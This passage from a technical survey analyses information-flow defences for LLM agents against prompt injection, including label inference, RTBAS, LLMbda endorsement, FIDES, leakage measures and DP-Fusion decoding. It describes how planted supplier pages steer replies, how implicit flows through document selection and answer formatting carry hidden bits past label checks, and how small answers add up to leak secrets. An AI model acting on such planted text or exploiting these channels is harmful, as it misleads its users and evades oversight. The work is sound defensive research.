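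All these methods need somebody to decide in advance which data a reply may use. Having the system identify which documents mattered would be more convenient. Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues (2024) do this in *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models* by testing whether a smaller context would have supported the same reply.

Their procedure first lets the model write a reply y from the full context C. It then considers a more permissive label L′ and keeps only the documents that may flow to L′. Call this smaller context C′. The procedure accepts L′ if

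U(y, C) − U(y, C′) ≤ λ

where λ is a tolerance chosen by the designer and U measures how well a context predicts the reply. They use negative perplexity for U. Perplexity is the inverse of the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gives to the reply's tokens, so a lower value means a better prediction.

Suppose the tokens of Monday's note have a geometric mean probability of 0.5 with every document in the context, and 0.4 without the supplier's page. The perplexities are then 2 and 2.5, a difference of 0.5. The smaller context would be acceptable with a tolerance of 0.6 but not with one of 0.2.

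Passing this test does not make the original note trustworthy. In a note of 80 tokens, removing the page might change only the probability of "immediately", from 0.5 to 0.001. This 500-fold drop multiplies the note's perplexity by 500^(1/80) ≈ 1.08, raising it from, say, 2 to about 2.16. A tolerance of 0.2 would accept the context without the page, even though the page was largely responsible for the most dangerous word.

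Siddiqui and colleagues deal with this by discarding the original reply. They run the model again with only the chosen documents and give the new reply the more permissive label. The planted advice would then have no direct way into the note.

To save time, the procedure tests one subset of documents per label instead of every subset. It starts from the most restrictive label and stops following a path when the prediction becomes too poor. This search finds all the most permissive acceptable labels only if adding a document never makes the prediction worse. The paper acknowledges that this assumption can fail, since irrelevant text can make a model's predictions worse.

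The evaluation used synthetic personal details, news articles and agent conversations. On every dataset, the method found the exact label in at least 75% of cases and improved on the full context's label in at least 50%. In more than 85% of cases from the agent conversations, it gave a more permissive label than a baseline that prompted a model to predict the label.

In *RTBAS* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a screener reads the labelled history before the model writes anything and marks the passages that seem relevant to the next step. The system joins the labels of those passages and puts a blank marker in place of every message whose label is more restrictive than the joined one. The model then continues from what remains. If the resulting tool call would break the policy, the system asks the user.

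They built two screeners. One is a second language model that names the relevant passages. The other is a small neural network that uses an open model's attention scores, and it classified passages correctly in 81% of test cases. They report that, on AgentDojo, RTBAS prevented all targeted attacks that broke the policy, with about a 2% loss of utility under attack. They also criticise Siddiqui and colleagues' search because they estimate that it needs 16 to 64 extra model calls for four to six labels, while their own screener needs a single call.

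Both systems have a gap in the same place. The final reply is computed only from the chosen inputs, but the choice was made with everything in view. If σ(C) is the set of documents that the system selects from the full context C, the new reply y′ has the distribution

P(y′ given σ(C))

A hidden document can change this distribution through an implicit flow, by changing σ(C), even though the model never reads that document when it writes y′.

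Suppose the company approves eight suppliers, and its ordering tool accepts text shaped by any of them but by nobody else. The assistant's context holds one offer from each supplier and a page written by a stranger. With labels that name each writer, the selection may keep any combination of the eight offers, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possibilities. The stranger's page can influence which one the system picks, which amounts to at most

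log₂ 256 = 8 bits

The page might lead the system to keep only the most expensive offer. The assistant would then recommend that offer in a note whose label doesn't mention the stranger, and the ordering tool would accept the note.

Eight bits is an upper limit. With only two labels, trusted and untrusted, the choice is between using only the trusted documents and using all of them, which carries at most one bit. With the report's four labels, a system like RTBAS could pass up to two bits at each model call, or up to 40 bits over 20 calls. The amount an attacker could actually send depends on how well a planted page can steer the selection.

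Zhong and colleagues argue that the screener's mistakes "cannot compromise security", because the model never receives the masked messages. A screener that marks too much causes needless confirmations, and one that marks too little leaves the model without information it needs. Masking prevents a wrong guess from letting restricted text directly into the reply, but the selection problem remains, because the screener's correct decisions can depend on restricted text as much as its mistakes do. The blank markers also reveal that hidden messages exist and how many there are.

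Siddiqui and colleagues similarly claim that their method never gives an overly permissive label. The claim is reasonable for the second model call alone, where the label covers every document the model receives. But noninterference compares whole runs, including the step that selects those documents.

The usual repair for an implicit flow is to add the decision's label to the reply's label. Here the decision depended on the whole context, so the reply would get the label that the method was meant to avoid. To keep the lower label, the system would have to make the decision using only permitted information, such as a list of documents in the user's instruction. The second run would then be an ordinary separate call.

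The methods still have some use. Regenerating a note without the supplier's page removes the page's wording and most opportunities to plant advice through it. But anyone who relies on the lower label accepts that information can still flow through the selection, and should record that in the promise.

### Endorsement as a declared exception

Sometimes the assistant must act on untrusted data. If the user wants to pay the amount on a supplier's invoice, there may be no trusted copy of the amount. Endorsement relabels the value as trusted because the developer or the planner has decided to accept it. The value still comes from an untrusted source, so noninterference no longer holds for integrity.

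The LLMbda rule lets an endorsement replace only the integrity part of a label:

new label = program-counter label ⊔ (chosen integrity, original confidentiality)

A program might try to endorse a value labelled (untrusted, confidential) by relabelling it (trusted, public). If the program reached this point through branches that depended only on trusted, public data, the result is (trusted, confidential), because the rule doesn't let an endorsement make a value public. If the content of an untrusted page determined whether the endorsement ran, the program-counter label is untrusted and so is the result.

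Garby and colleagues prove that endorsement does not weaken the confidentiality guarantee. They consider an observer who can see all public data, whether trusted or untrusted. Endorsing a value doesn't change whether this observer can see it, because public values were already visible and confidential values stay hidden. Probabilistic noninterference therefore holds for this observer, whatever untrusted inputs the attacker chooses and whatever the program endorses. The guarantee still allows secrets to affect whether a run finishes.

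In the purchasing example, carelessly endorsing Monday's note could make the company pay in advance, but it could not make the price list public.

The separation depends on the two parts of the label staying independent. This form of LLMbda has no instruction that makes confidential data public. Some systems allow a disclosure if a trusted decision led to it, which is how Costa and colleagues interpret one combination of their example policies. In such a system, endorsing a planted instruction could allow a leak.

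LLMbda's theorem does not limit how often a plan endorses data. Randori's model writes its endorsements before it sees the outside data, so a planted page cannot directly prompt one. But the user's own request may lead the model to write one, as it did when the user told the agent to follow a payment file. Garby and colleagues suggest restricting which values a program may endorse, for example to a short list of permitted answers, and stopping endorsed code from generating further code that contains endorsements.

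APPA offers a narrower exception, in which an approval covers one exact tool call and changes no labels. If Ben approves an advance payment of £4,000 to the supplier, the payment can go ahead, but Monday's note remains labelled (untrusted, confidential). A request for £5,000, or another for £4,000 the next day, needs a new approval. An endorsed note, by contrast, would count as trusted every time the assistant used it.

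## Measuring a flow in bits

An assistant violates noninterference if it tells a supplier "your offer is too high" based on a confidential price list, and also if it sends the supplier the whole list. The second message reveals far more, but noninterference concerns only whether a message depends on the prices. Quantitative information flow measures how much a message reveals about them, called leakage, in bits.

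Some systems must leak information to do their job. Smith (2009), in *On the Foundations of Quantitative Information Flow*, gives the example of an election, which must publish the tally but keep each vote secret. A login program that rejects a wrong guess reveals that the guess is not the password. Chatzikokolakis, Alvim and colleagues (2013), in *Measuring Information Leakage using Gain Functions*, ask whether anyone can show that such leaks are small.

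### A reply as a channel

A channel is a table of probabilities with a row for each value x of the hidden input and a column for each observation y that the observer might make. The entry in row x and column y is P(y given x). Suppose a supplier wants to know whether the company's current price is high or low, and sees only whether the assistant asks it for a quote.

| Current price | Assistant asks for a quote | Assistant stays silent |
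|---|---|---|
| high | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| low | 0.2 | 0.8 |

If the two rows were identical, the channel would satisfy probabilistic noninterference and the supplier would learn nothing. To measure the effect of the difference between them, we also need the supplier's prior, which is the probability it gives to each price before it sees anything. Let the two be equally likely. The usual measures then follow one rule:

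information leaked = initial uncertainty − remaining uncertainty

They differ in how they define uncertainty. Shannon entropy, the classic choice, is the average number of bits needed to record the hidden value efficiently:

H(X) = sum over x of p(x) × log₂(1 ÷ p(x))

Here it is 1 bit at the start. If the assistant asks for a quote, the probability of a high price rises to 0.8 and the entropy falls to about 0.72 bits. Silence leaves the same amount. The average entropy that remains after an observation is H(X given Y), so

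Shannon leakage = H(X) − H(X given Y) ≈ 1 − 0.72 = 0.28 bits

Smith considers only programs that have one secret input and always finish. To use his definitions for an assistant, we have to hold the rest of the context fixed and count a missing reply as a possible observation.

### Two programs with similar Shannon leakage

By 2009, researchers were beginning to agree on Shannon leakage as the standard measure. Smith objected that it can badly misjudge the danger from an attacker who gets one guess. Take a secret 64-bit number, with every value equally likely, and two programs:

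- Program A outputs the secret if it is a multiple of 8, and otherwise outputs 1.
- Program B outputs the last 9 bits of the secret.

Program B leaks 9 bits and leaves 55 unknown. An attacker who has seen its output can guess the whole secret with probability 2⁻⁵⁵, or about one in 36 quadrillion.

Program A outputs 1 with probability 7/8, and each of the 2⁶¹ multiples of 8 with probability 2⁻⁶⁴. For a program without randomness, the Shannon leakage is the entropy of the output:

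7/8 × log₂(8/7) + 2⁶¹ × 2⁻⁶⁴ × 64 ≈ 0.17 + 8 = 8.17 bits

By this measure Program A is slightly safer than Program B. But in one run out of eight, Program A simply prints the secret.

Averaging causes the problem. When Program A outputs 1, about 63.8 bits of uncertainty remain, and when it outputs the secret, none remain. The average is 7/8 × 63.8 ≈ 55.8 bits, although no run leaves an attacker with 55.8 bits.

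Measuring the average number of guesses doesn't help either. After Program A runs, an attacker's first guess succeeds one time in eight, but the average is still about 7 × 10¹⁸ guesses because the hard cases dominate it.

### The chance that one guess succeeds

Smith's alternative starts from that chance. The vulnerability of a secret is the probability of its most likely value, which is what an attacker would guess:

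V(X) = largest p(x)

After an observation, the attacker picks the most likely value given what it saw. On average, this succeeds with probability

V(X given Y) = sum over y of the largest p(x) × P(y given x)

Min-entropy leakage is the ratio of the two, in bits:

min-entropy leakage = log₂(V(X given Y) ÷ V(X))

Each bit of leakage therefore doubles the chance that one guess succeeds. In the supplier's case, the chance rises from 0.5 to 0.8, so the leakage is log₂ 1.6 ≈ 0.68 bits.

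| | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|
| Shannon leakage | about 8.17 bits | 9 bits |
| Chance that one guess succeeds | about 1/8 | 2⁻⁵⁵ |
| Min-entropy leakage | about 61 bits | 9 bits |

When every secret is equally likely and the program has no randomness, min-entropy leakage is the logarithm of the number of possible outputs. A password check has two outputs, so it leaks 1 bit, even though it nearly always rejects the guess. That leak only raises the chance of guessing a 64-bit password from 1 in 2⁶⁴ to 2 in 2⁶⁴.

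### Weighting a guess by what it is worth

Min-entropy leakage measures the threat from an attacker who makes one guess, and Smith acknowledges with a third program that there are other threats. Program C outputs the secret with its last three bits set to 1, so it always narrows the secret down to eight values. Its min-entropy leakage is 61 bits, almost the same as Program A's. But an attacker with several guesses would prefer Program C. If a wrong guess would set off an alarm, the attacker would prefer Program A, because its output shows whether the attacker has the secret.

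Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues (2012), in *Measuring information leakage using generalized gain functions*, handle such cases with a gain function g(w, x), which gives the value to the attacker of making guess w when the secret is x. The attacker chooses the w with the highest expected gain:

V_g before = largest, over w, of the sum over x of p(x) × g(w, x)

V_g after = sum over y of the largest, over w, of the sum over x of p(x) × P(y given x) × g(w, x)

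The leakage is log₂(V_g after ÷ V_g before). If g is 1 for a correct guess and 0 for a wrong one, this is min-entropy leakage. Here are the expected gains for three kinds of attacker. In the last row, the attacker gains 1 for a correct guess, 0 for a wrong one and 1/2 for not guessing.

| Attacker | Before | After Program A | After Program C |
|---|---|---|---|
| One guess | 2⁻⁶⁴ | about 1/8 | 1/8 |
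| Eight guesses | 2⁻⁶¹ | about 1/8 | 1 |
| One guess, or a safe 1/2 | 1/2 | 9/16 | 1/2 |

Alvim and colleagues also cover attackers who benefit from guessing part of a secret, a property of it, or a value close to it. For example, suppose the company's price is a whole number of pounds from 1 to 100, all equally likely, and the assistant reveals which band of ten it lies in. The supplier's chance of guessing the exact price rises from 1% to 10%. But if an estimate within £5 is good enough for negotiating, its chance of success rises from 11% to 100%.

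A later variant, in *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage via Generalized Gain Functions* (2022), applies the gain function to the probability of guessing correctly and measures leakage as the ratio of the expected gain after the observation to the expected gain before it.

A gain function's usefulness depends on how well the designer knows the attacker. The company may not know whether a supplier would value the exact price, a rough price or just the date the current contract ends.

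### Counting the possible replies

Capacity avoids that problem by taking the worst case. The capacity of a channel is the largest leakage it allows under any prior. If the observer can see only n different things,

capacity ≤ log₂ n

If the attacker gets one guess, the leakage is at most log₂ n, where n is the number of possible outputs. No probability P(y given x) is more than 1, so each of the n terms in V(X given Y) is at most V(X), and their sum is at most n × V(X). The same argument holds for any non-negative gain function, so seeing one of n outputs can't multiply an attacker's expected gain by more than n. Shannon leakage has the same limit because it can't exceed the entropy of the output, which is at most log₂ n.

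The designer can calculate this bound from the number of possible outputs alone, without knowing the prior, the attacker's gain function or any of the model's probabilities. The earlier eight-bit limit was such a bound, because a system that may keep any combination of eight suppliers' offers has 2⁸ = 256 possible selections.

| What the model may return | Possible replies | Most it can carry |
|---|---|---|
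| Yes or no | 2 | 1 bit |
| One of four delivery slots | 4 | 2 bits |
| A note of 80 tokens, from a vocabulary of 100,000 | 100,000⁸⁰ | about 1,330 bits |
| A reply of 200 tokens from the same vocabulary | 100,000²⁰⁰ | about 3,320 bits |

The bound is nearly useless for free text. Identifying one price out of a million possibilities takes about 20 bits, so if the sixty-word note is 80 tokens long, it could carry 66 such prices. The note almost certainly reveals far less, but we can't establish that from the bound.

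The bound is useful for short answers if the possible outcomes are counted correctly. If a yes-or-no question can also end in a visible error, there are three outcomes and the limit is log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits. Ordinary code must also enforce the set of answers. If it passes on the model's raw text, "yes", "Yes" and "yes" followed by three spaces are different replies, and an attacker could use the differences to send extra information. It is safer to convert the text to a single stored value for each permitted answer and discard the original.

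### Type labels and short lists

Costa and colleagues build this idea into the labels of FIDES. In addition to its integrity and confidentiality, a value can carry a type, and the types are in order of how much information they can hold:

yes/no ⊑ a choice from a fixed list ⊑ free text

The isolated model, which reads hidden data for the planner, answers in a format the planner sets in advance. Constrained decoding enforces the format by blocking any token that would break it. A yes-or-no answer drawn from a public web page gets the label (untrusted, public, yes/no), and a policy may let values with that label influence important actions. Costa and colleagues justify this by arguing that untrusted data then has at most one bit of influence.

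In their example, a user asks the agent to read three emails and create a calendar event if one of them requests a meeting. The agent takes five steps:

1. Fetch the emails into a variable that the planner can't see.
2. Ask the isolated model whether they contain a meeting request, with only yes or no permitted.
3. Show the planner the answer.
4. If the answer is yes, ask the isolated model for the date, time and participants, and store them in a second variable.
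5. Create the event from the second variable.

The planner never reads an email, so an attacker can't give it new instructions. Strictly, its context now contains untrusted data, but the designers relax their policy to allow this because a single yes or no is unlikely to carry an attack. The one-bit limit applies only to the decision to create an event. The event's details are free text from the email, and the attacker may have written all of them.

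There is little evidence yet about how well type labels work in practice. Costa and colleagues left constrained decoding out of their evaluation because most AgentDojo tasks didn't need it.

The same argument can be used in LLMbda to bound the influence that an endorsement allows. Garby and colleagues describe an agent that asks an isolated model to sort an email into one of a few categories and then uses the category as the subject of its reply. The email tool accepts only trusted subjects, so the agent endorses the category. With n categories, whoever wrote the email can influence the subject by at most log₂ n bits.

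Their wrapper for such endorsements has to endorse the model's answer before comparing the endorsed copy with a fixed list. If the copy is on the list, the wrapper returns it. Otherwise, it returns the original, still labelled untrusted. If the wrapper checked the answer first, the endorsement would depend on a decision based on untrusted data and so have no effect.

The list of allowed answers must not depend on untrusted data, because an attacker who could add entries could increase the channel's capacity. Garby and colleagues leave a formal proof of the bound to future work. The count should probably include one more outcome, since a program can behave differently when an answer is not on the list. With four categories, that gives log₂ 5 ≈ 2.32 bits instead of 2.

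A short list cannot cover the account numbers that the agent reads from new invoices. Garby and colleagues' banking agent endorses account numbers and amounts, which the wrapper would reject. The purchasing company could let its assistant choose among the accounts of eight approved suppliers, which would limit an attacker to 3 bits, but the assistant could then not pay any other supplier without help.

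### How small answers add up

A limit on each answer does not limit a conversation. Thirty choices from a list of four allow 4³⁰ = 2⁶⁰ different sequences, so together they can carry

30 × log₂ 4 = 60 bits

That is enough for two eight-digit account numbers, at about 27 bits each. To use this capacity, an attacker would need something to turn the sequence of choices back into numbers later, which a planner that writes code could do in one line.

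FIDES's types don't track the total number of bits revealed over several answers. When FIDES combines two labels, the join takes the larger type, so joining yes/no with yes/no gives yes/no. The label is therefore the same after thirty yes-or-no answers as after one, although thirty answers can carry up to 30 bits. A policy that depends on the total needs a separate counter.

Adding the limits is safe even if each question depends on earlier answers, because the number of possible transcripts is at most the product of the numbers of possible answers to each question. But the sum can be much larger than the real leakage. Smith compares two ways of testing a secret. Suppose a price has 2²⁰ (about a million) equally likely values.

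| Twenty questions of this kind | Leakage of one question | Chance of guessing the price afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| "Is the price exactly this?" | 1 bit | about 1 in 50,000 |
| "Is the price at most this?" | 1 bit | certain |

Twenty questions that rule out one value at a time can distinguish only 21 cases, while twenty that halve the range each time can distinguish far more. Both kinds of question leak the same amount when asked once, so a counter that adds one bit per question would stop them at the same point.

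The counter also has to add up everything revealed about the secret across all sessions and suppliers. If the assistant starts a new count every morning, a supplier that gets one well-chosen answer per working day can learn this price in four weeks, and two suppliers that share their answers can learn it in two weeks.

### When one bit is enough

For integrity, the question is how much an attacker can shape a trusted output. In *Quantification of Integrity* (2010), Clarkson and Schneider use two measures. Contamination is the amount of information from untrusted inputs that reaches trusted outputs. If U is the untrusted input, T the trusted input and Y the trusted output, it is

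contamination = H(U given T) − H(U given Y and T)

Contamination is Shannon leakage with the untrusted input in place of the secret. If the supplier's page is equally likely to specify any of four delivery slots, and the assistant always chooses that slot, the contamination is 2 bits.

Suppression is the amount of information that should be in the output but is missing. Suppose the assistant is supposed to report which of four equally likely faults an inspection found, but a supplier's page makes it write "minor scratches" every time. A reader learns nothing about the real fault, so the suppression is the full 2 bits. If the supplier never changes its page, the contamination is zero, because an output can't carry information about an input that has only one value. Measuring contamination alone would therefore not show that the report is useless.

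Confidentiality has no counterpart to suppression. Nobody's secret is at risk because a message contains less than it should.

The capacity bound also protects integrity much less than confidentiality. An attacker who sees a yes-or-no answer about a secret can at most double its expected gain, because guessing without the answer would already achieve at least half as much. This limit doesn't apply to an attacker who influences the answer, because that attacker doesn't have to guess. Suppose an assistant is asked "Should we pay this invoice in advance?" and says yes once in 10,000 times when nobody has tampered with the page it reads. If a sentence planted in the page makes it say yes every time, the supplier's chance of an advance payment rises 10,000-fold, even though the output is only one bit.

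Limiting how far the page can change the probability of each answer, as differential privacy does, would address this directly. Limiting the number of answers only ensures that the attacker chooses from options somebody else wrote. This still helps, because the attacker can't add a new recipient or tool call, but the protection depends on how harmful the worst option is. One bit is enough to create a calendar event by mistake, which is a nuisance, or to pay £4,000 before any goods arrive, which may be irreversible.

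### Why exact leakage is hard to compute

Since capacity can overstate leakage so badly, it would be better to calculate the actual leakage. But Yasuoka and Terauchi (2010), in *Quantitative Information Flow – Verification Hardness and Possibilities*, proved that computing it exactly is #P-hard even for programs that have no loops and use only true-or-false variables. This means it is at least as hard as counting the true-or-false assignments that satisfy a logical formula, which is generally much harder than finding one.

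Suppose a program outputs the secret if the secret satisfies a formula, and otherwise outputs a fixed message such as "none". If k secrets satisfy the formula and at least one doesn't, the program has k + 1 possible outputs. When all secrets are equally likely, its min-entropy leakage is log₂(k + 1), so anyone who could compute the leakage exactly could also calculate k.

Tests can't easily confirm a small leak either. A tester can expose a violation of noninterference with two runs, but needs more than a million runs with different outputs to show that a program without randomness leaks more than 20 bits of an evenly distributed secret.

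A language model makes both problems worse. The channel has a row for every possible price list and, with 200-token replies, a column for each of the 100,000²⁰⁰ possible replies. Someone with access to the model's probabilities can calculate a single entry, but not the whole table.

Attacks do give a lower bound, because the best possible attacker must do at least as well as the one in the experiment. When Fairoze and colleagues' decoder recovered 82% of four-digit numbers from Claude Opus 4.6, it raised the chance of a correct guess from 1 in 10,000 to 0.82. That corresponds to a min-entropy leakage of at least

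log₂(0.82 ÷ 0.0001) ≈ 13.0 bits

out of the 13.3 bits in the number, subject to the usual sampling error. A decoder that fails gives no such assurance in the other direction, because a better one may succeed. That leaves a wide gap between what an experiment can demonstrate and what the number of possible replies allows, and only the upper figure can support a promise about attacks that nobody has tried.

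### Where a bit budget makes sense

A bit budget is a policy that lets a fixed number of bits pass and then blocks further answers or asks a person. For a secret, a budget of b bits guarantees that

chance of a correct guess afterwards ≤ 2ᵇ × chance beforehand

How much protection this gives depends almost entirely on the chance beforehand. With a budget of 10 bits:

| Secret | Best guess beforehand | Limit afterwards |
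|---|---|---|
| A random 128-bit key | 2⁻¹²⁸ | 2⁻¹¹⁸ |
| One of a million equally likely prices | 1 in 1,000,000 | about 1 in 1,000 |
| Whether the company pays more than the supplier's offer | 1/2 or more | no protection |

The budget is easy to defend for the key. For the price, it limits exact guesses but may allow a close estimate to leak, which could be all a supplier wants. Even one bit is too large a budget for the yes-or-no fact. Much of the confidential material in an ordinary company's documents is more like the price or the yes-or-no fact than the key.

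For integrity, the company should be willing to accept any permitted answer, and any sequence of answers within the budget, even if an attacker chose it. The purchasing assistant could reasonably let a supplier's page determine which of four delivery slots it books, if the warehouse can handle all four and the assistant books only once per order. It should not let the page determine whether the company pays in advance.

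## Bounding how far the output probabilities can move

A limit on how far a supplier's page may change each output probability can stop the page from making an advance payment far more likely, which a bit budget can't do. This limit relaxes probabilistic noninterference by letting the distribution of replies differ slightly between contexts.

Real systems can hardly ever achieve exact noninterference, so Di Pierro, Hankin and Wiklicky, in *Approximate Non-Interference*, accept two behaviours as non-interfering if the difference between them is below a threshold. In one of their examples, a program copies the last bit of a secret number into a public variable half the time, and otherwise sets the variable by tossing a fair coin. The variable ends up as 1 with probability 3/4 if the secret is odd and 1/4 if it is even.

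They measure the largest change in the probability of any single result, which here is 1/2. This measure works better for a program with two results than for prose. Suppose the purchasing assistant has 1,000 equally likely ways to write that the current price is high, and 1,000 different, equally likely ways to write that it is low. Changing the price changes the probability of any single note by at most 0.001, but anyone who reads the note learns whether the price is high or low.

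Comparing sets of replies avoids this problem. Let c and c′ be two contexts that differ only in the protected text. The total-variation form requires, for every set S of replies,

|P(S given c) − P(S given c′)| ≤ d

The largest such difference is the statistical distance d, which is 1 for the two kinds of note. A small d can still be dangerous when an event is rare. With d = 0.01, a supplier's page could raise the chance of an advance payment from 0.01% to about 1%, and the assistant could print the whole price list in one run in a hundred.

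The ratio form limits multiplication instead of addition:

P(S given c) ≤ e^ε × P(S given c′)

and the same with c and c′ exchanged. In Di Pierro and colleagues' program, the largest ratio is 3, so ε = ln 3 ≈ 1.1. If ε is zero, the condition becomes exact probabilistic noninterference.

This bound is differential privacy applied to part of a context. Differential privacy comes from work on databases, where it ensures that one person's record has little effect on the probability of any published answer. Here the protected text takes the place of the record.

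| ε | Largest change in any probability |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.11 times |
| 1 | 2.7 times |
| 3 | 20 times |
| 10 | 22,000 times |
| 20 | 485 million times |

### From ratios to bits

A ratio bound also limits min-entropy leakage. Alvim, Andrés and colleagues (2011), in *Differential Privacy*, proved that if a secret has v possible values and the bound holds between any two of them,

min-entropy leakage ≤ log₂(v × e^ε ÷ (v − 1 + e^ε))

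For a database of u people, the limit is u times as large. They also showed that some mechanisms reach it, so no lower limit follows from ε alone. Barthe and Köpf derived information-theoretic bounds for differentially private mechanisms at about the same time.

With ε = 3 and a million equally likely prices, the leakage is at most 4.3 bits, and the chance of guessing the price can rise from one in a million to about 20 in a million. With only two possible prices, the leakage is at most 0.93 bits, but the chance of guessing correctly can rise from 50% to 95%.

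A small leakage does not imply a finite ε. Suppose a price is equally likely to be high or low, and an assistant states which it is in one run out of 1,000 and writes a fixed message otherwise. A reader with one guess is then right 50.05% of the time, a leakage of about 0.001 bits. But no finite ε holds for this assistant, because it sometimes writes "high" when the price is high and never when the price is low. A finite bound on the ratio therefore rules out rare but complete disclosures, which may barely change an average.

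### Enforcing a bound while the model writes

The software that picks each token can enforce the bound ε for every page a supplier might write, whereas tests cannot establish that it holds for all of them. Fairoze and colleagues suggest that protecting secrets in a context may require guarantees about how the model generates text.

At each step, the software runs the model with the protected text and without it. It then samples the next token from a mixture of the two distributions:

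p = λ × p_with + (1 − λ) × p_without

The text has no effect at λ = 0 and its full effect at λ = 1. The software chooses the largest λ that keeps the mixture close enough to p_without. It must then pick the token at random from the mixture. If it always took the most likely token, a tiny change in the probabilities could raise a token's chance of being picked from 0 to 1.

Suppose the next word of the payment advice is "immediately" with probability 0.001 without the supplier's page and 0.5 with it. If ε is 0.1, the word's probability can rise only to about 0.0011, so λ can be no more than about 0.0002. The same λ applies to every other word at that step, so the page has almost no influence on any of them. *Optimal Domain-Aware Privacy Mechanisms for Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) criticises mixing with a fixed public distribution for this reason. When that distribution gives many tokens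 little or no probability, the mixture may have to stay much closer to it than to the private one.

Alternatively, the software can clip every token's score to a fixed range before converting the scores into probabilities, so no text can make a token much more likely than the others. Clipping needs only one run of the model, but a narrow range also makes sensible words little more likely than nonsense.

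Differentially private training protects the training data, so it does not provide this bound. *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* (2026) reports a test in which GPT-2 Small was fine-tuned this way, and an observer with access to the model's internal states could still match all 1,500 new prompts to their states.

### DP-Fusion

Thareja, Nakov and colleagues (2025), in *DP-Fusion*, use mixing to paraphrase confidential documents:

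1. A tagger marks the sensitive words and sorts them into groups, such as names and dates.
2. The software makes one version of the document with placeholders for every group, and one further version per group that reveals only that group.
3. For each new token, the model runs on every version, and the software finds the largest acceptable λ for each group.
4. The software averages the mixtures, samples a token and adds it to the paraphrase.

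With m groups, each token takes m + 1 runs of the model, although they can run in parallel.

DP-Fusion limits each token's Rényi divergence of order 2 instead of its largest ratio. For a mixture p and the distribution q without the group, this is

ln(sum over tokens of p² ÷ q)

with a matching limit in the other direction. Because the sum averages over tokens, one rare word restricts the mixture less. In the example with "immediately", a limit of 0.1 allows λ ≈ 0.02, so the word's probability can rise elevenfold, to about 1.1%. The divergences add up over a reply, and a formula converts the total into a slightly weaker ratio bound:

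P(S given c) ≤ e^ε × P(S given c′) + δ

Here δ allows for a small probability that the ratio limit fails. Thareja and colleagues set it to 0.001.

They tested the method on 100 cases from the European Court of Human Rights with Qwen 2.5 7B, a fairly small open model, and paraphrases of up to 900 tokens. An attacker tried to pick the hidden details out of five candidates, so random guessing would succeed 20% of the time. In the table, perplexity measures how well each method predicts the original document, and lower is better.

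| Method | Perplexity | Success of one attack |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase of the original | 1.03 | 62.7% |
| DP-Fusion, loosest setting | 1.43 | 29.3% |
| DP-Fusion, strictest setting | 1.46 | 26.0% |
| Paraphrase of the redacted document | 1.46 | 27.7% |

Even at its loosest setting, DP-Fusion reversed only about 8% of the rise in perplexity that redaction caused. A judging model preferred DP-Fusion's paraphrases to those of the redacted document in 45% of comparisons at the strictest setting and 56% at the loosest. Two older methods, DP-Prompt, which clips scores, and DP-Decoding, which mixes the model's distribution with a uniform one, did far worse and never got below a perplexity of 3.9.

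The total ε for DP-Fusion ranged from 16 to 66, which is too large to explain the attacker's poor results. At ε = 16 the factor is about 9 million, so the bound would allow an attacker with five candidates to succeed almost every time. Guaranteeing that this attacker succeeds less than 30% of the time would require a total ε of about 0.54, or 0.0006 for each of 900 tokens. The experiment is evidence that the tested attacks fail, but the bound does not rule out better ones.

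A test on medical reports, in which 56% of the characters were private, shows a larger gain in quality. With a divergence limit of 10 per token, the paraphrases had a similarity of 0.83 to the originals, compared with 0.84 without protection and 0.50 after redaction. The attacks succeeded 17% of the time, compared with 69% without protection. But this test treated all private words as one group, and for one group the conversion formula gives

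ε = 2 × divergence limit × number of tokens + ln(1 ÷ δ)

At this setting every token adds 20 to ε, so the formal guarantee is empty after the first word.

The guarantee also covers only the words that the tagger marks. The best tagger tested missed 3.9% of people's names. Labels based on where a text came from avoid this problem, since the software has a record of which page it fetched.

Work from 2026 mainly aims to use up ε more slowly. *Only Pay What You Must Spend* (2026) protects only the difference between the scores with and without a private document, and uses ε only when the system needs private text. *Mask-Free Privacy Extraction and Rewriting* (2026) copies ordinary words unchanged and regenerates only the sensitive passages, so the ε it uses depends on their length. Its guarantee covers changes within the passages it detects. Long inputs remain difficult, and *DP-MIND* (2026)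 finds that earlier methods do not systematically address contexts of a million tokens.

### How small limits add up

A reply's probability is a product over its tokens, so the ratios multiply. If every token has an ε of 0.1, a reply of 200 tokens has

P(y given c) ÷ P(y given c′) ≤ (e^0.1)²⁰⁰ = e²⁰ ≈ 485 million

Each word's probability changes by at most about 11%, but the bound on the whole reply promises almost nothing.

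This is the worst case, in which every token shifts as far as possible in the same direction. A standard theorem on differential privacy gives a total ε of about 9.5 if the designer accepts a δ of one in a million. The factor is then about 14,000, which is still large.

To keep the total ε at 3, the software could allow each of the 200 tokens an ε of 0.015, which lets a token's probability change by about 1.5%. *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* (2026) divides a related privacy budget evenly over the expected number of tokens, though it protects fine-tuning data rather than a context.

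Some methods reduce the total privacy loss by choosing examples at random, so any one record is probably not used in a given step. Retrieval systems instead choose the most relevant documents. *Membership Inference Attacks for Retrieval Based In-Context Learning for Document Question Answering* (2026) warns that without random selection the privacy loss can grow quickly after only a few steps.

### Reading the bound for integrity

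For integrity, the supplier's page is the protected part of the context, and S is the set of replies that request a harmful action. Suppose the assistant would request an advance payment with probability one in a million without the page. With a total ε of 3,

P(payment with the page) ≤ e³ × 1/1,000,000 ≈ 20 in a million

With a total ε of 20, the right-hand side is 485, and since no probability can exceed 1, the bound is empty.

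Unlike a check on tool calls, the bound also protects actions that the assistant ought to take. An assistant that sends a safety warning 99% of the time without the page omits it 1% of the time. With ε = 3, the page can raise the omission rate to at most 20%, so the assistant still sends the warning at least 80% of the time.

The bound is useful only if the harmful action is rare to begin with. If the assistant would make the payment 10% of the time without the attacker's page, ε = 3 sets no useful limit. A tester can measure this starting probability because it doesn't depend on the attacker's page, but showing with 95% confidence that it is at most one in a million takes about 3 million runs without a payment.

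Thareja and colleagues tested DP-Fusion against planted instructions. They took 100 questions with retrieved passages and inserted each of ten instructions into one passage. Each instruction was to repeat a phrase such as "I AM GOD", and an attack succeeded if the model's output contained the phrase word for word.

| Divergence limit per token | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| No defence | 51.2% |
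| 0.001, 0.01 or 1 | 0% |
| 5 | 0.2% |
| 10 | 12.8% |
| 100 | 51.9% |

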